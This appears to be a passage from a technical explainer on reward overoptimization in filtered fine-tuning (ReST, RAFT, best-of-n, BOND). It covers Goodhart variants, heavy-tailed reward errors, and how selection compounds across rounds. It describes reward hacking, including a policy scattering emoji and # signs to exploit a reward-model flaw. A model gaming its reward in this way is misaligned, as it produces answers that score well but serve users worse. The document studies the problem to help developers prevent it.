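Now suppose that gold reward $g$ is also normal, again with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and has a correlation of $r$ with the proxy. If the two are jointly normal, answers with a proxy score of $s$ have an average gold reward of $rs$. Averaging over the kept answers gives

$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid s > t] = r\,\frac{\varphi(t)}{q}.$$

So the gold gain is always $r$ times the proxy gain. With a correlation of 0.6, the four kept shares in the first table give gold gains of 0.48, 1.05, 1.60 and 2.02 standard deviations. The gap between the proxy and gold gains widens from 0.32 to 1.35. A stricter cutoff still always raises gold reward in this model, though the increase may not be worth the extra sampling.

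The factor is smaller when both rewards are measured in raw points rather than standard deviations. If the proxy equals gold reward plus independent noise, each extra point of proxy brings only $r^2$ points of gold, which is 0.36 for a correlation of 0.6. Gao and colleagues derive this factor as the variance of gold reward divided by the variance of the proxy. Breeders call the equivalent ratio heritability, the share of the variance in a trait such as weight that comes from genes rather than from things offspring don't inherit, such as feed.

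The correlation shrinks under selection because the kept answers have similar scores, so noise accounts for more of the differences between them. A correlation of 0.6 in the full batch becomes 0.41 among the top half, 0.29 among the top 10% and 0.23 among the top 1%. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that with normal errors the correlation tends to zero as the cutoff rises, but extremely slowly. A weak correlation among the kept answers therefore doesn't establish overoptimization, as gold reward may still be rising.

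The noise need not be independent of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the reward model's error correlate with gold reward while keeping both normal. At high cutoffs the mean gold reward grows in proportion to the cutoff, with the factor

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c},$$

where $a$ is the variance of gold reward, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance. The factor is positive whenever gold reward varies more than the error. It can turn negative only if $a+c$ does, and then the proxy is negatively correlated with gold reward from the start. So in the normal model, raising the cutoff either always helps or always hurts. Gold reward can't rise at first and fall later, which is the pattern that Gao and colleagues observed when they optimized against reward models.

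### When a higher cutoff lowers gold reward

Raising the cutoff slightly removes the answers that score just above it. If those answers are worse than the average kept answer, the mean gold reward rises. If they are better, it falls. With $G(t)$ for the mean gold reward of the kept answers, $m(t)$ for that of answers scoring exactly $t$, and $f(t)$ for the density of scores at the cutoff,

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = \frac{f(t)}{q}\,\bigl[G(t) - m(t)\bigr].$$

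This holds for any distribution. In the padded-answer example at the start, raising the cutoff from 8 to 9.5 removed an answer with a gold reward of 7 when the kept answers averaged 5.5, so the average fell. In the normal model with a positive correlation, the answers at the cutoff are always worse than the kept average, so gold reward can fall only if score and quality are related in some other way.

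Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, supply the usual names for what can go wrong. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Regressional Goodhart is the effect in the normal model, where selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise, so the kept answers are worse than their scores suggest. No imperfect measure avoids it. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases so unusual that the familiar relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. The proxy may have come from too few observations, or a different mechanism may operate at the extremes. (The paper's two other forms, causal and adversarial, arise when someone intervenes in the system or works against the measure.)

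If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, moderate selection for length improves the answers. Strong selection produces answers longer than any in that data, and their extra length no longer helps and may annoy the reader. Gao and colleagues use this example of the length bias described earlier, and they attribute the fall in gold reward in their experiments mainly to extremal Goodhart.

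A small change to the normal model can produce such a fall. In the changed model, the correlation is still 0.6 for proxy scores up to 2 standard deviations, but above 2, average gold reward drops by one point for each additional point of proxy score.

| Kept share | Proxy gain | Gold gain, normal model | Gold gain, reversal above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1.05 | 0.93 |
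| 1% | 2.67 | 1.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 2.02 | −0.15 |

Only 2.3% of the starting policy's answers score above 2, so the flaw has little effect on an unfiltered sample, lowering the overall correlation from 0.60 to 0.57. But keeping the top 1% yields less gold reward than keeping the top 10%, and keeping the top 0.1% yields less than not filtering. The best cutoff is about 1.6, which keeps 5% of answers. This is well below the score where the proxy becomes inaccurate, because the kept answers already include the overrated ones, and raising the cutoff increases their share.

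The KL divergence depends only on the share kept, so it is the same in both versions of the model. A developer who sees 4.61 nats knows how strongly the filter selected, but not whether gold reward rose or fell.

### What a correlation can guarantee

The reversal example makes it unclear how much a high correlation on unfiltered answers should reassure a developer. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this correlation to define reward hacking. Under its definitions, a reward function is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and reward hacking happens when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's. The correlation seen under the base policy broke down under optimization in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in training a language model on human feedback.

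They also prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, using the chi-squared divergence instead of KL. The chi-squared divergence is the squared probability ratio, averaged under the base policy, minus one. For a hard cutoff it equals $1/q - 1$. Over the kept shares in the table, it rises from 1 to 9, 99 and 999, while the KL divergence rises only from 0.69 to 6.91.

For normal scores and a hard cutoff, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a worst case of the same kind. Writing $i$ for the proxy gain $\varphi(t)/q$,

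$$\text{gold gain} \;\ge\; r\,i - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{q} - 1 - i^2}.$$

The subtracted term is the most harm that can come from the part of gold reward that the score doesn't predict. With a correlation of 0.9, the guaranteed gain is 0.46 standard deviations when the filter keeps 50% of the answers and 0.52 when it keeps 10%. When it keeps 1%, the worst case is a loss of 1.78 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.6, no gain is guaranteed even when the filter keeps half of the answers.

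The worst case is contrived, because it requires quality to drop abruptly right at the cutoff. Still, a correlation measured on ordinary answers is weak evidence about the highest-scoring 1%, because those answers barely affect it. To justify a strict cutoff, a developer needs gold ratings of answers that score that high.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Gold reward can also fall back when the reward model's errors are pure chance, if very large errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

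$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{cx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } c > 0.$$

The normal distribution is light-tailed. Power laws, which describe quantities such as large financial losses, are heavy-tailed.

The tail of the error distribution matters because a score is the sum of quality and error. When both are normal, extreme values of either are so rare that a very high score usually combines fairly high quality with a fairly large error. When the error is heavy-tailed and quality isn't, a very high score most likely comes from a very large error on an answer of average quality.

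Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove both halves of this for a hard cutoff, assuming that error is independent of quality:

- If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the definition above) and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, the mean gold reward of the kept answers returns to its starting value as the cutoff rises. They call this catastrophic Goodhart.
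- If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, the mean gold reward grows without limit.

A rough imitation of a heavy tail shows how the first result arises. In this example, the normal model has a correlation of 0.6, and one answer in 200, chosen regardless of quality, triggers a glitch that scores it above every normal answer. When the top 10% of answers are kept, 5% of those kept are glitched, and the gold gain is 1.01 standard deviations. When 1% are kept, half are glitched, and the gain falls to 0.87. When 0.1% are kept, all are glitched, and the gain is zero.

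If reward errors are independent of answer quality, filtering can't lower gold reward below its starting value. A better answer is at least as likely to pass any cutoff as a worse one, so the kept answers are on average at least as good as the full batch. If a strict filter leaves the policy worse than it began, the errors must depend on quality.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimated when a stricter cutoff starts to lower gold reward, in a case where quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the proxy's errors have a power-law tail. As the kept share shrank, mean gold reward rose, then dropped sharply back towards its starting value. They suggest that keeping a share smaller than about $\sqrt{1/r^2 - 1}$ can be counterproductive, where $r$ is the correlation between proxy and gold reward. The smallest safe share is then about half of the answers for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Safely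 keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Those limits would rule out almost every filter in use, but they depend heavily on the assumptions. If the error is exponential, which is on the border between light and heavy tails, gold reward levels off and stays there. In another of their examples, quality also follows a power law, with a much thinner tail than the error's, and harm appears only once the filter keeps as few as around one sample in four million. The rule is best read as a general warning about heavy tails, not as a way to set $q$.

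The outcome can be far worse when error depends on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but has a slightly thicker tail for worse answers. As the cutoff rises, the mean gold reward falls without limit, because the extreme scores come from the largest errors, which here occur on the worst answers. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, where low-quality answers have large errors, gold reward falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the tail is lighter.

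A filter can fail even when the reward model's errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward model that scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 2, on answers within one standard deviation of average quality. At high cutoffs, nearly all the answers that pass are middling ones with large positive errors, so the gold gain can't stay above one standard deviation as the cutoff rises.

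Kwa's team tested two open reward models. They scored 16,000 short texts from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked approximately normal. The distribution of scores on random strings of tokens was less clear, but still consistent with a light tail. They also searched directly for inputs with extreme scores, but a policy that gave the best input from the search 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward while being about 13 nats from the starting model.

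Light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too. Sampling 16,000 texts also reveals little about answers that a policy would write only after several rounds of training. But if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, gold reward should keep rising, and Gao's experiments show that it doesn't. Kwa and colleagues conclude that error and quality probably depend on each other, because answers that trigger large errors tend to have features people dislike. That fits Gao's explanation, extremal Goodhart. Both suggest that a developer should worry more about systematic flaws, such as rewarding padding, than about rare extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones don't.

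### The reward that a cutoff implies

Filtering looks quite different from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, in which the developer trains the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\hat r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

for some reward $\hat r$ and penalty strength $\beta$. In fact every filter has an equivalent problem of this form. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, bring the known cases together in a framework they call GRAFT. They developed it for models that generate images and molecules, but this result applies to any model that produces samples.

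The argument takes two steps. The policy that maximizes the objective above is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$. A filter that accepts answer $y$ with probability $a(y)$ produces a distribution proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,a(y)$. The two are identical if

$$\hat r(y) = \beta \log a(y).$$

So a filter solves a KL-regularized problem, but with a reshaped reward in place of the reward model's score. A hard cutoff accepts an answer with probability 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Since $\log 1$ is 0 and $\log 0$ is minus infinity, the implied reward is

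$$\hat r(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } R(y) > \tau \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

As in ReST's filtered loss, all passing answers count the same, so the entire gain in proxy reward comes from eliminating failures. The penalty strength $\beta$ also has no effect, because multiplying 0 or minus infinity by a positive number changes nothing. In KL-penalized training, a developer raises the selection pressure by lowering $\beta$ and keeps the reward fixed. With a hard cutoff, the developer can raise it only by raising $\tau$, which changes the reward, so a rising cutoff schedule optimizes a different objective at each step.

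Best-of-n acts like a cutoff whose implied reward falls gradually instead of all at once. An answer is selected if the other $n-1$ samples all score lower, so its implied reward is $(n-1)\,\beta\log F$, where $F$ is the fraction of the policy's answers that score no higher. For $n = 10$ and $\beta = 1$, the median answer gets −6.2, an answer at the 90th percentile gets −0.9, and one at the 99th gets −0.1. The reward is therefore nearly flat among the highest-scoring answers and steep lower down.

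Both implied rewards depend only on how an answer ranks. Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the reward, a common remedy for heavy tails, prevents catastrophic Goodhart in KL-penalized training. But squeezing the scores into a fixed range without changing their order leaves the same answers in the top 1%, so it doesn't protect a filter that keeps a fixed share. Protecting such a filter from overrated answers requires a better reward model or a larger share.

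A developer can also filter without a hard cutoff by using classical rejection sampling, which accepts an answer with probability $e^{(R - R_{\max})/\beta}$, where $R_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the score. The accepted answers follow the distribution that KL-penalized training on the original score aims for. If the scores are normally distributed, that target is the same bell curve shifted upwards, and a shift of $d$ standard deviations has a KL divergence of $d^2/2$. Raising the mean score by 1.75 standard deviations therefore takes 1.54 nats, compared with 2.30 for a hard cutoff. However, when $\beta$ is small, very few answers are accepted and the rest are wasted.

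Aminian and colleagues study a compromise called soft best-of-n, which picks one of the $n$ samples at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked. In their analysis and experiments, this method reduced overoptimization, especially when the proxy reward model was poor.

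## Raising the cutoff within a batch and across batches

A developer can add selection pressure by filtering the same batch again at a higher cutoff, or by sampling a new batch from the improved policy and filtering that. ReST does both. If fine-tuning were perfect, only the last cutoff applied to a batch would matter. Selection pressure compounds across batches, however, because each new batch comes from a policy already trained on the answers selected in earlier rounds.

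### Several cutoffs on one batch

On a fixed batch, filtering at 0.7, then 0.8 and then 0.9 leaves the same answers as filtering at 0.9 from the start, because every answer that scores above 0.9 also scores above the lower cutoffs. The ideal target that Gulcehre and colleagues derive for an Improve step also depends only on the batch and the current cutoff, and the batch doesn't change until the next Grow step. If three Improve steps keep the top 50%, 25% and 10% of a batch of model samples, the final target is log 10, or 2.30 nats, from the policy that generated them, and it would be the same without the first two steps.

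In the ReST experiments, the number of Improve steps and the way the cutoff rose had a large effect on the final reward. This is probably because an Improve step never quite reaches its target in practice. Each step starts from the previous step's policy and uses a lower learning rate and less data. The German–English batch held 16 million examples, and each Improve step ran for 500,000 updates. A filter that kept the top 1% would leave only 160,000 examples for those updates. A lenient first cutoff lets the policy learn from a large dataset before it moves to a small one that it could memorize.

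In a simple model, the sequence of cutoffs affects the final policy even without overfitting. Suppose scores are normally distributed and, after each Improve step, half of the policy's answers come from the filtered distribution and half from the previous policy. One step at the top 10% raises the mean score by 0.88 standard deviations. Three steps at the top 50%, 25% and 10% raise it by 1.30, but three steps at the top 10% raise it by 1.54. The rising schedule beats the single step only because it trains for longer. To find out whether raising the cutoff helps, a developer would have to compare the rising schedule with a run that does the same number of updates, all at the final cutoff.

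Reusing a batch for several updates can also hurt performance. *Accelerating Inference of Masked Image Generators via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested this with a reinforcement-learning method for an image generator. More updates per batch saved sampling time, but they trained the model on images from an outdated policy and risked overfitting. A single update per batch performed best, though it made training slower. ReST instead reuses each batch to reduce sampling.

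### Each new batch multiplies the selection

Suppose the developer samples a new batch from the policy after each round. If the policy has learned the top 10% of its old answers perfectly, every answer in the new batch comes from that top 10%. Keeping the top 10% of the new batch therefore keeps the top 1% of the original distribution, and a third round keeps the top 0.1%.

The KL divergences add up. Each round makes the surviving answers $1/q_t$ times as likely as before, where $q_t$ is the share of round $t$'s batch that passes the last cutoff applied to it. The final policy's divergence from the starting one is therefore

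$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_t \log\frac{1}{q_t}.$$

Keeping the top 10% of samples in each of three rounds gives a total of 6.91 nats. The sum has one term per batch, regardless of how many Improve steps each batch goes through, so a developer can keep a running total of the pressure that a schedule calls for.

Because selection compounds across rounds, repeated rounds also need fewer samples than a single strict cutoff. Keeping the top 0.1% in one round takes 1,000 samples per kept answer, while three rounds that each keep the top 10% take ten samples per kept answer per round, or 30 in all. This makes it easy to select harder than the reward model's accuracy justifies.

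Best-of-$K$ compounds in the same way. Let $F$ be the fraction of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than some value. The best of $K$ samples scores no higher than that value with probability $F^K$, because all $K$ samples must score no higher than it. If the policy learns this distribution and the developer takes the best of $K$ again, the probability becomes $(F^K)^K = F^{K^2}$. After $t$ rounds it is $F^{K^t}$, which is best-of-$K^t$ sampling from the starting policy. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this identity. Repeated selection doesn't compound on a fixed batch, because choosing the best of the same eight answers again returns the same answer.

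### Three schedules over three rounds

The way the developer defines the cutoff determines whether optimization pressure builds up across rounds. The table compares three schedules that all start by keeping the top 10% of samples. The calculations assume normally distributed scores and perfect fine-tuning. Cutoffs and gains are in standard deviations of the starting policy's scores. The last column uses the earlier example, in which gold reward starts to fall once the proxy score passes 2 standard deviations.

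| Schedule | Cutoff in each round | Share kept in each round | Original distribution left | KL (nats) | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff | 1.28, 1.28, 1.28 | 10%, 100%, 100% | 10% | 2.30 | 1.75 | 0.93 |
| Cutoff raised by 0.5 each round | 1.28, 1.78, 2.28 | 10%, 37%, 30% | 1.1% | 4.49 | 2.62 | 0.59 |
| Top 10% of each batch | 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 | 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.1% | 6.91 | 3.37 | −0.15 |

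With a fixed cutoff, the selection pressure would disappear after one round if fine-tuning fully matched the policy to the answers that passed, because every new answer would then pass. Real fine-tuning only partly matches them, so the pressure fades more slowly. If each round moves the policy halfway to the distribution of passing answers, 10% of answers pass in the first round, 55% in the second and 78% in the third. A fixed cutoff therefore limits its own effect, which is useful when the developer trusts the reward model only up to a certain score.

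As the kept share grows, a fixed cutoff selects less but leaves more data to train on. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyses repeated fine-tuning on answers that pass a fixed cutoff. A better policy produces more answers that pass, which gives the next round more training data and can improve the policy again. In this analysis, the loop sustains improvement for a while, but the score then levels off below the maximum.

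Keeping a fixed percentage of samples raises the absolute cutoff from round to round. When the developer keeps the top 10% each time, the score needed to pass climbs from 1.28 to 3.09. In the example, gold reward peaks at 0.93 after the first round, drops to 0.55 after the second and ends below its starting value, while proxy reward rises throughout. Imperfect fine-tuning slows the rise in the cutoff but doesn't stop it. With halfway learning, the cutoffs are 1.28, 2.09 and 2.72. RAFT's best-of-$K$ rule also raises the cutoff over a run, even though its settings never change.

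An explicitly rising cutoff falls between the other two here, though a steeper one could exceed either. Equal steps in score apply increasing pressure. Raising the cutoff by 0.5 each time keeps 37% of the second batch and 30% of the third, and further steps would keep less each time. The schedule also depends on the policy improving as the cutoff rises. If fine-tuning had left the policy unchanged, the third cutoff would pass only about 1% of its answers, possibly too few to train on. A percentage rule would still fill the training set, so the developer might not notice that fine-tuning had failed.

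### ReST's reward and human ratings

ReST explicitly raised the cutoff within each batch. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, Gulcehre and colleagues chose cutoffs from 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, where 0 keeps the whole batch. They ran five Improve steps on the German–English data, four on a much larger Chinese–English dataset and two on an internal English–Chinese one, skipping the lowest cutoffs when they needed fewer steps. Each Improve step raised the average reward on held-out sentences for all three datasets.

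The German–English results, which are average rewards on a scale of 0 to 100, show the effect of higher cutoffs separately from the effect of a new batch.

| Policy | Grow steps | Improve steps per batch | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting policy | 0 | 0 | 70.9 |
| Fine-tuned on an unfiltered batch | 1 | 0 | 71.9 |
| ReST, one batch | 1 | 4 | 77.8 |
| ReST, two batches | 2 | 3 | 83.1 |

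Training on the policy's unfiltered samples together with the human translations added one point. Four Improve steps on the same batch added 5.9 more, and a second batch with three Improve steps added another 5.3. On the internal dataset, the second batch added only 0.8 points.

The same cutoffs also have a different effect on a second batch. After the first batch, the policy averaged 77.8, so a cutoff of 0.7 would have been below its average and removed only its weaker translations. ReST requires the first cutoff to exceed the batch's mean reward, so the whole schedule rises from one batch to the next.

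Human raters saw a source sentence with two translations, one from the supervised policy and one from a ReST variant, and scored each from 0 to 6. The variants with the largest gains in reward weren't the ones with the largest gains in human score. Raters scored one Grow step highest, and a second step led to overoptimization, raising the proxy reward but lowering the human score. The effect was mild, because every ReST variant still scored significantly higher than the supervised policy.

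Gulcehre and colleagues think the reward model becomes less accurate as more Grow and Improve steps move the policy further from the initial policy. One result fits this explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning achieved the highest reward of the training losses they tried, but a variant whose loss included a KL penalty scored well with human raters. The variants also differed in other ways, including a learned value function, so the penalty may not be the only reason for the good ratings.

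Another sign is that after only three Improve steps, the best of 200 samples reached a reward of 1, the highest possible, and outscored the human reference translations. At that point the reward model can't distinguish a better translation from the one already selected. The researchers suggest, as future work, collecting human ratings of the latest policy's translations between Grow steps and fine-tuning the reward model on them.

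### What the improvement guarantee covers

The ReST paper argues that raising the cutoff always improves the policy. If the cutoff is at least the current policy's average reward, every kept answer scores above that average, so a policy trained on the kept answers has a higher average. Training with the next, higher cutoff then raises the average again.

Every reward in this argument is the reward model's score, so the guarantee holds regardless of how good the reward model is. In the earlier four-answer example, it holds at each cutoff, yet the cutoff of 9.5 lowers gold reward. A developer therefore can't use the guarantee to decide how far to raise the cutoff.

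It also assumes that fine-tuning reproduces the filtered distribution. Liu and colleagues point out that under this assumption a single round would lift any policy above the cutoff, however weak it was to begin with, which doesn't happen in practice. They replace it with a guarantee for limited data. For scores between 0 and 1 and one sampled answer per question, the new policy's average reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no lower than

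$$\tau\left(1-\frac{Z}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of kept answers, $Z$ is the average chance of passing the cutoff, $\alpha$ is the chance on the hardest question, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies that fine-tuning could produce. A higher cutoff increases $\tau$ but reduces $n$. It can also increase $Z/\alpha$, if hard questions lose more of their answers than easy ones. Beyond some point a stricter cutoff promises less, even in proxy reward. Sampling more answers per question helps with both problems, because more questions then have at least one answer that passes.

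### How far real fine-tuning falls short

The compounding formulas give very large numbers. Five ideal rounds of best-of-8 equal best-of-32,768 from the starting policy. The KL divergence is

$$\log 32{,}768 - \frac{32{,}767}{32{,}768} \approx 9.4 \text{ nats},$$

and with normal scores the mean reward would rise by about 4.1 standard deviations, compared with 1.4 after the first round.

Actual RAFT runs fall far short of this ideal. In Dong and colleagues' runs at a temperature of 1.0 with $K = 8$, the reward stopped rising after about 15 to 18 rounds. Fifteen ideal rounds would be equivalent to choosing the best of $8^{15}$, or 35 trillion, answers, at a divergence of 30 nats.

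The run that trained at temperature 0.7 gives the clearest comparison, because the tests used the same temperature. One perfect round would have raised the mean reward by 2.64 points, from 0.772 for the starting policy to 3.41 for its best-of-8 answers. The entire run gained 1.43 points, just over half as much. The gap between training and test prompts, which was large at this temperature, explains some of the difference. Even so, the multiplication rule greatly overstates what fine-tuning achieved.

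ReST's figures allow a similar estimate. The best ReST policy needed fewer than ten samples per sentence to match the supervised policy's best-of-200 reward. Taking the best of 10 samples from a best-of-20 policy is equivalent to best-of-200 sampling, so ReST training was equivalent to at least best-of-20 selection. An ideal best-of-20 policy diverges from the supervised policy by about 2.05 nats.

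The shortfall comes partly from the fine-tuning loss, which lowers the probability of losing answers only indirectly. When Sessa's team trained policies to match best-of-8 on a summarization task, a policy trained only on the winners reached lower reward than one whose loss also penalized answers unlikely under the best-of-8 distribution. RAFT's training was also brief, with two passes per round over the selected answers from 2,048 prompts.

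A policy can earn less reward than another even if it has moved just as far from where it started. Dong and colleagues measured the KL divergence after each round of RAFT under four strengths of the optional KL penalty. Stronger penalties reduced both the divergence and the final reward, which fell from 2.143 with no penalty to 2.087, 2.038 and 2.029 at coefficients of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1. *Back to Basics* (2024) compared RAFT with RLOO, a policy-gradient method, using two samples per prompt and a weak penalty. Both ended equally far from the starting policy, but RAFT had the lower reward, so some of its movement had not improved the reward.

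### Repeating a weak selection many times

BOND, from Google DeepMind, deliberately uses compounding. It trains a policy to imitate best-of-$n$ sampling from a second copy of the model, called the anchor. The iterative version then moves the anchor to the improved policy and repeats. With $n = 2$, each round's target is only the better of two answers, but ten complete rounds would equal best-of-1,024 sampling from the original anchor.

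Sessa and colleagues tested this on news summaries. They moved the anchor every 1,000 training steps, with $n$ set to 2 or 4, and compared the results with single targets of best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16. Reward levelled off in the single-target runs, soonest for the smallest $n$, while the runs with a moving anchor kept improving. When they plotted each policy's reward ranking against its KL divergence, both kinds of run fell on essentially the same curve.

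Many weak selections take the model through the same policies as one strong selection, at least as measured by proxy reward. Splitting the selection into small steps takes less compute and makes training more stable, but it doesn't protect against a flawed reward model. The researchers warn that too large an $n$ eventually causes overoptimization. A single best-of-16 target limits selection to that level, but iteration reaches a large effective $n$ even if nobody chose one.

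The method of updating the anchor affects the result. In an experiment with Gemma 7B, an open Google model, one run copied the policy into the anchor every 50 steps. Another updated the anchor at every step as a moving average of the policy's weights. Both gained reward at the same rate, but the moving average produced a much smaller KL divergence. An extra penalty on distance from the anchor further improved the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Google used the moving-average version to train the Gemma 1.1 models.

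In the Gemma experiments, the KL divergence grew roughly linearly during training. The best-of-$n$ formula predicts this, since every completed best-of-2 step eventually adds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The developers count not having to choose a penalty strength in advance as an advantage, but they still have to decide when to stop training, and that decision sets the selection pressure instead.

### Where endless selection leads

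What happens if nobody stops the run? Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied a generator that produces $K$ samples at a time, from which a curator picks one. The curator chooses sample $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, so higher rewards are likelier to win without always winning. The next generator learns only from the picks. The researchers prove that

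$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}\left[e^{r}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[e^{r}\right] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t\left[e^{r}\right]}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward that the starting generator can produce. As long as rewards vary, the average rises. It can't rise above the maximum, so the increases must die out, and the variance must shrink to zero. If the starting generator reaches the maximum with positive probability, the process converges to the starting distribution restricted to the samples that achieve it.

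When $K$ is very large, $t$ rounds of this curation give the same distribution as KL-penalized training with $\beta = 1/t$. Ten rounds therefore correspond to a penalty one-tenth as large as one round does. Repeating the cycle has the same effect as lowering the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, even if the developer changes no settings.

Ferbach and colleagues illustrated the result with an image generator trained on ten classes. In each round, it produced 50,000 images and was retrained on 2,500 selected from them. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the generator was producing only aeroplanes within ten rounds. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in any class, without explicitly favouring one, and the class proportions still became increasingly unequal. The classifier was apparently more confident about some classes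 than others, and repeated selection and retraining amplified the difference.

Language models can collapse in a similar way. In an early RAFT experiment, the reward model mistakenly scored answers higher if they contained emoji or the # sign, and the policy soon put these symbols at random positions in its output. Dong and colleagues fixed the problem by cleaning or deleting such answers after the reward filter.

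*SIFR* (2026) describes the same concentration in a family of image generators that learn from reward-weighted samples. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result, that iterative best-of-$n$ without mixing converges to a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time, as judged by the reward model.

These theorems concern the reward that does the selecting. For gold reward, Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, provide the missing condition. They consider curators of whom some follow the true reward and others a wrong one. The true reward is sure to rise only if the two rewards have a non-negative covariance among the current generator's samples. If the proxy $r$ does all the selecting and $K$ is large, their update rule reduces to an exact formula for gold reward $g$:

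$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}\left[e^{g}\right] = \mathbb{E}_t\left[e^{g}\right] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t\left[e^{g}, e^{r}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_t\left[e^{r}\right]}.$$

The subscript on the covariance matters most because it refers to the answers that the policy writes now, and selection changes those answers. In the example where gold reward falls above 2 standard deviations, the proxy and gold rewards have a correlation of 0.57 in the starting policy, but their covariance is slightly negative among the top 10% of answers. The same reward model can therefore be helpful in the first round and harmful in the second.

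### Mixing in other data

Adding data from a fixed source in every round can prevent the collapse. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if each training set contains $\lambda$ curated samples for every sample from the starting distribution, and $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$, the KL divergence never exceeds

$$-\log\bigl(1-\lambda(K-1)\bigr).$$

With $K = 8$, the condition allows fewer than one in eight training examples to be curated. At $\lambda = 0.1$, where one in 11 is curated, the divergence limit is 1.20 nats, about what a single ideal round of best-of-8 produces without mixing. In the image experiment, however, the class proportions stayed roughly equal when a third of the data was curated, which is more than the theorem allows for any $K$ of 3 or more. The average reward still rose before it levelled off.

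Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extend the theory to curators who disagree. They show that without mixing in reference data, the final distribution is unstable, so a small error in the reward can change it drastically. For example, if two kinds of answer are almost tied for the highest score, a tiny error decides which comes out ahead, and endless selection then gives that kind all of the probability. With enough reference data, a small change in the reward changes the final distribution only slightly. For finite $K$, their proof needs the reference share to exceed $1 - 1/K$. For $K = 8$, this means fewer than one in eight examples can be curated, the same limit as before.

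Mixing in real data only partly restores diversity, according to *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), which attributes the collapse to curation by a single reward. Wei and Zhang add that real data doesn't reliably fix a run in which the proxy and gold rewards have a negative covariance.

A developer can also mix policies instead of datasets. Yang and colleagues analyse a version of iterative best-of-$n$ in which each new policy is a weighted geometric average of the best-of-$n$ policy, the previous policy and the starting policy. With suitable weights, the policies converge to the solution of a problem with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and this penalty does not weaken over the iterations.

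ReST's human translations provide much weaker protection, because model samples outnumber them by about 100 to one in the German–English batch and the filter applies to the human translations too.

### Cutoffs that adjust during a run

A schedule fixed in advance can't adjust to how quickly the policy improves. Some recent work considers cutoffs that adjust to this, though the examples below apply them to something other than an answer's reward.

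*Drop the Act* (2026) filters out answers whose written reasoning looks like a performance. An answer passes if its performativity score is low enough, so a higher threshold here makes the filter more lenient. The paper proposes raising the threshold from 0.20 to 0.50 as a moving average of reward rises from 0.10 to 0.40. When this rule was applied afterwards to saved checkpoints from a coding run, it gave thresholds of 0.21 at 11% accuracy and 0.28 at 18%. These values are sensible, but the actual training runs used fixed thresholds, so whether the rule trains a better model is untested.

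This rule becomes less selective as the policy improves, whereas ReST raises its cutoffs. The reasoning is that a weak policy produces few rewarded answers and needs a more selective filter.

*DeepSearch* (2025) deliberately keeps its threshold fixed. It selects maths problems that the current model solves less than 25% of the time and concentrates further search on them. *DeepSearch* argues that an adaptive threshold would add settings to tune and make it harder to tell what caused an improvement. Even with a fixed threshold, the selection adapts somewhat, because problems drop out as the model learns to solve them.

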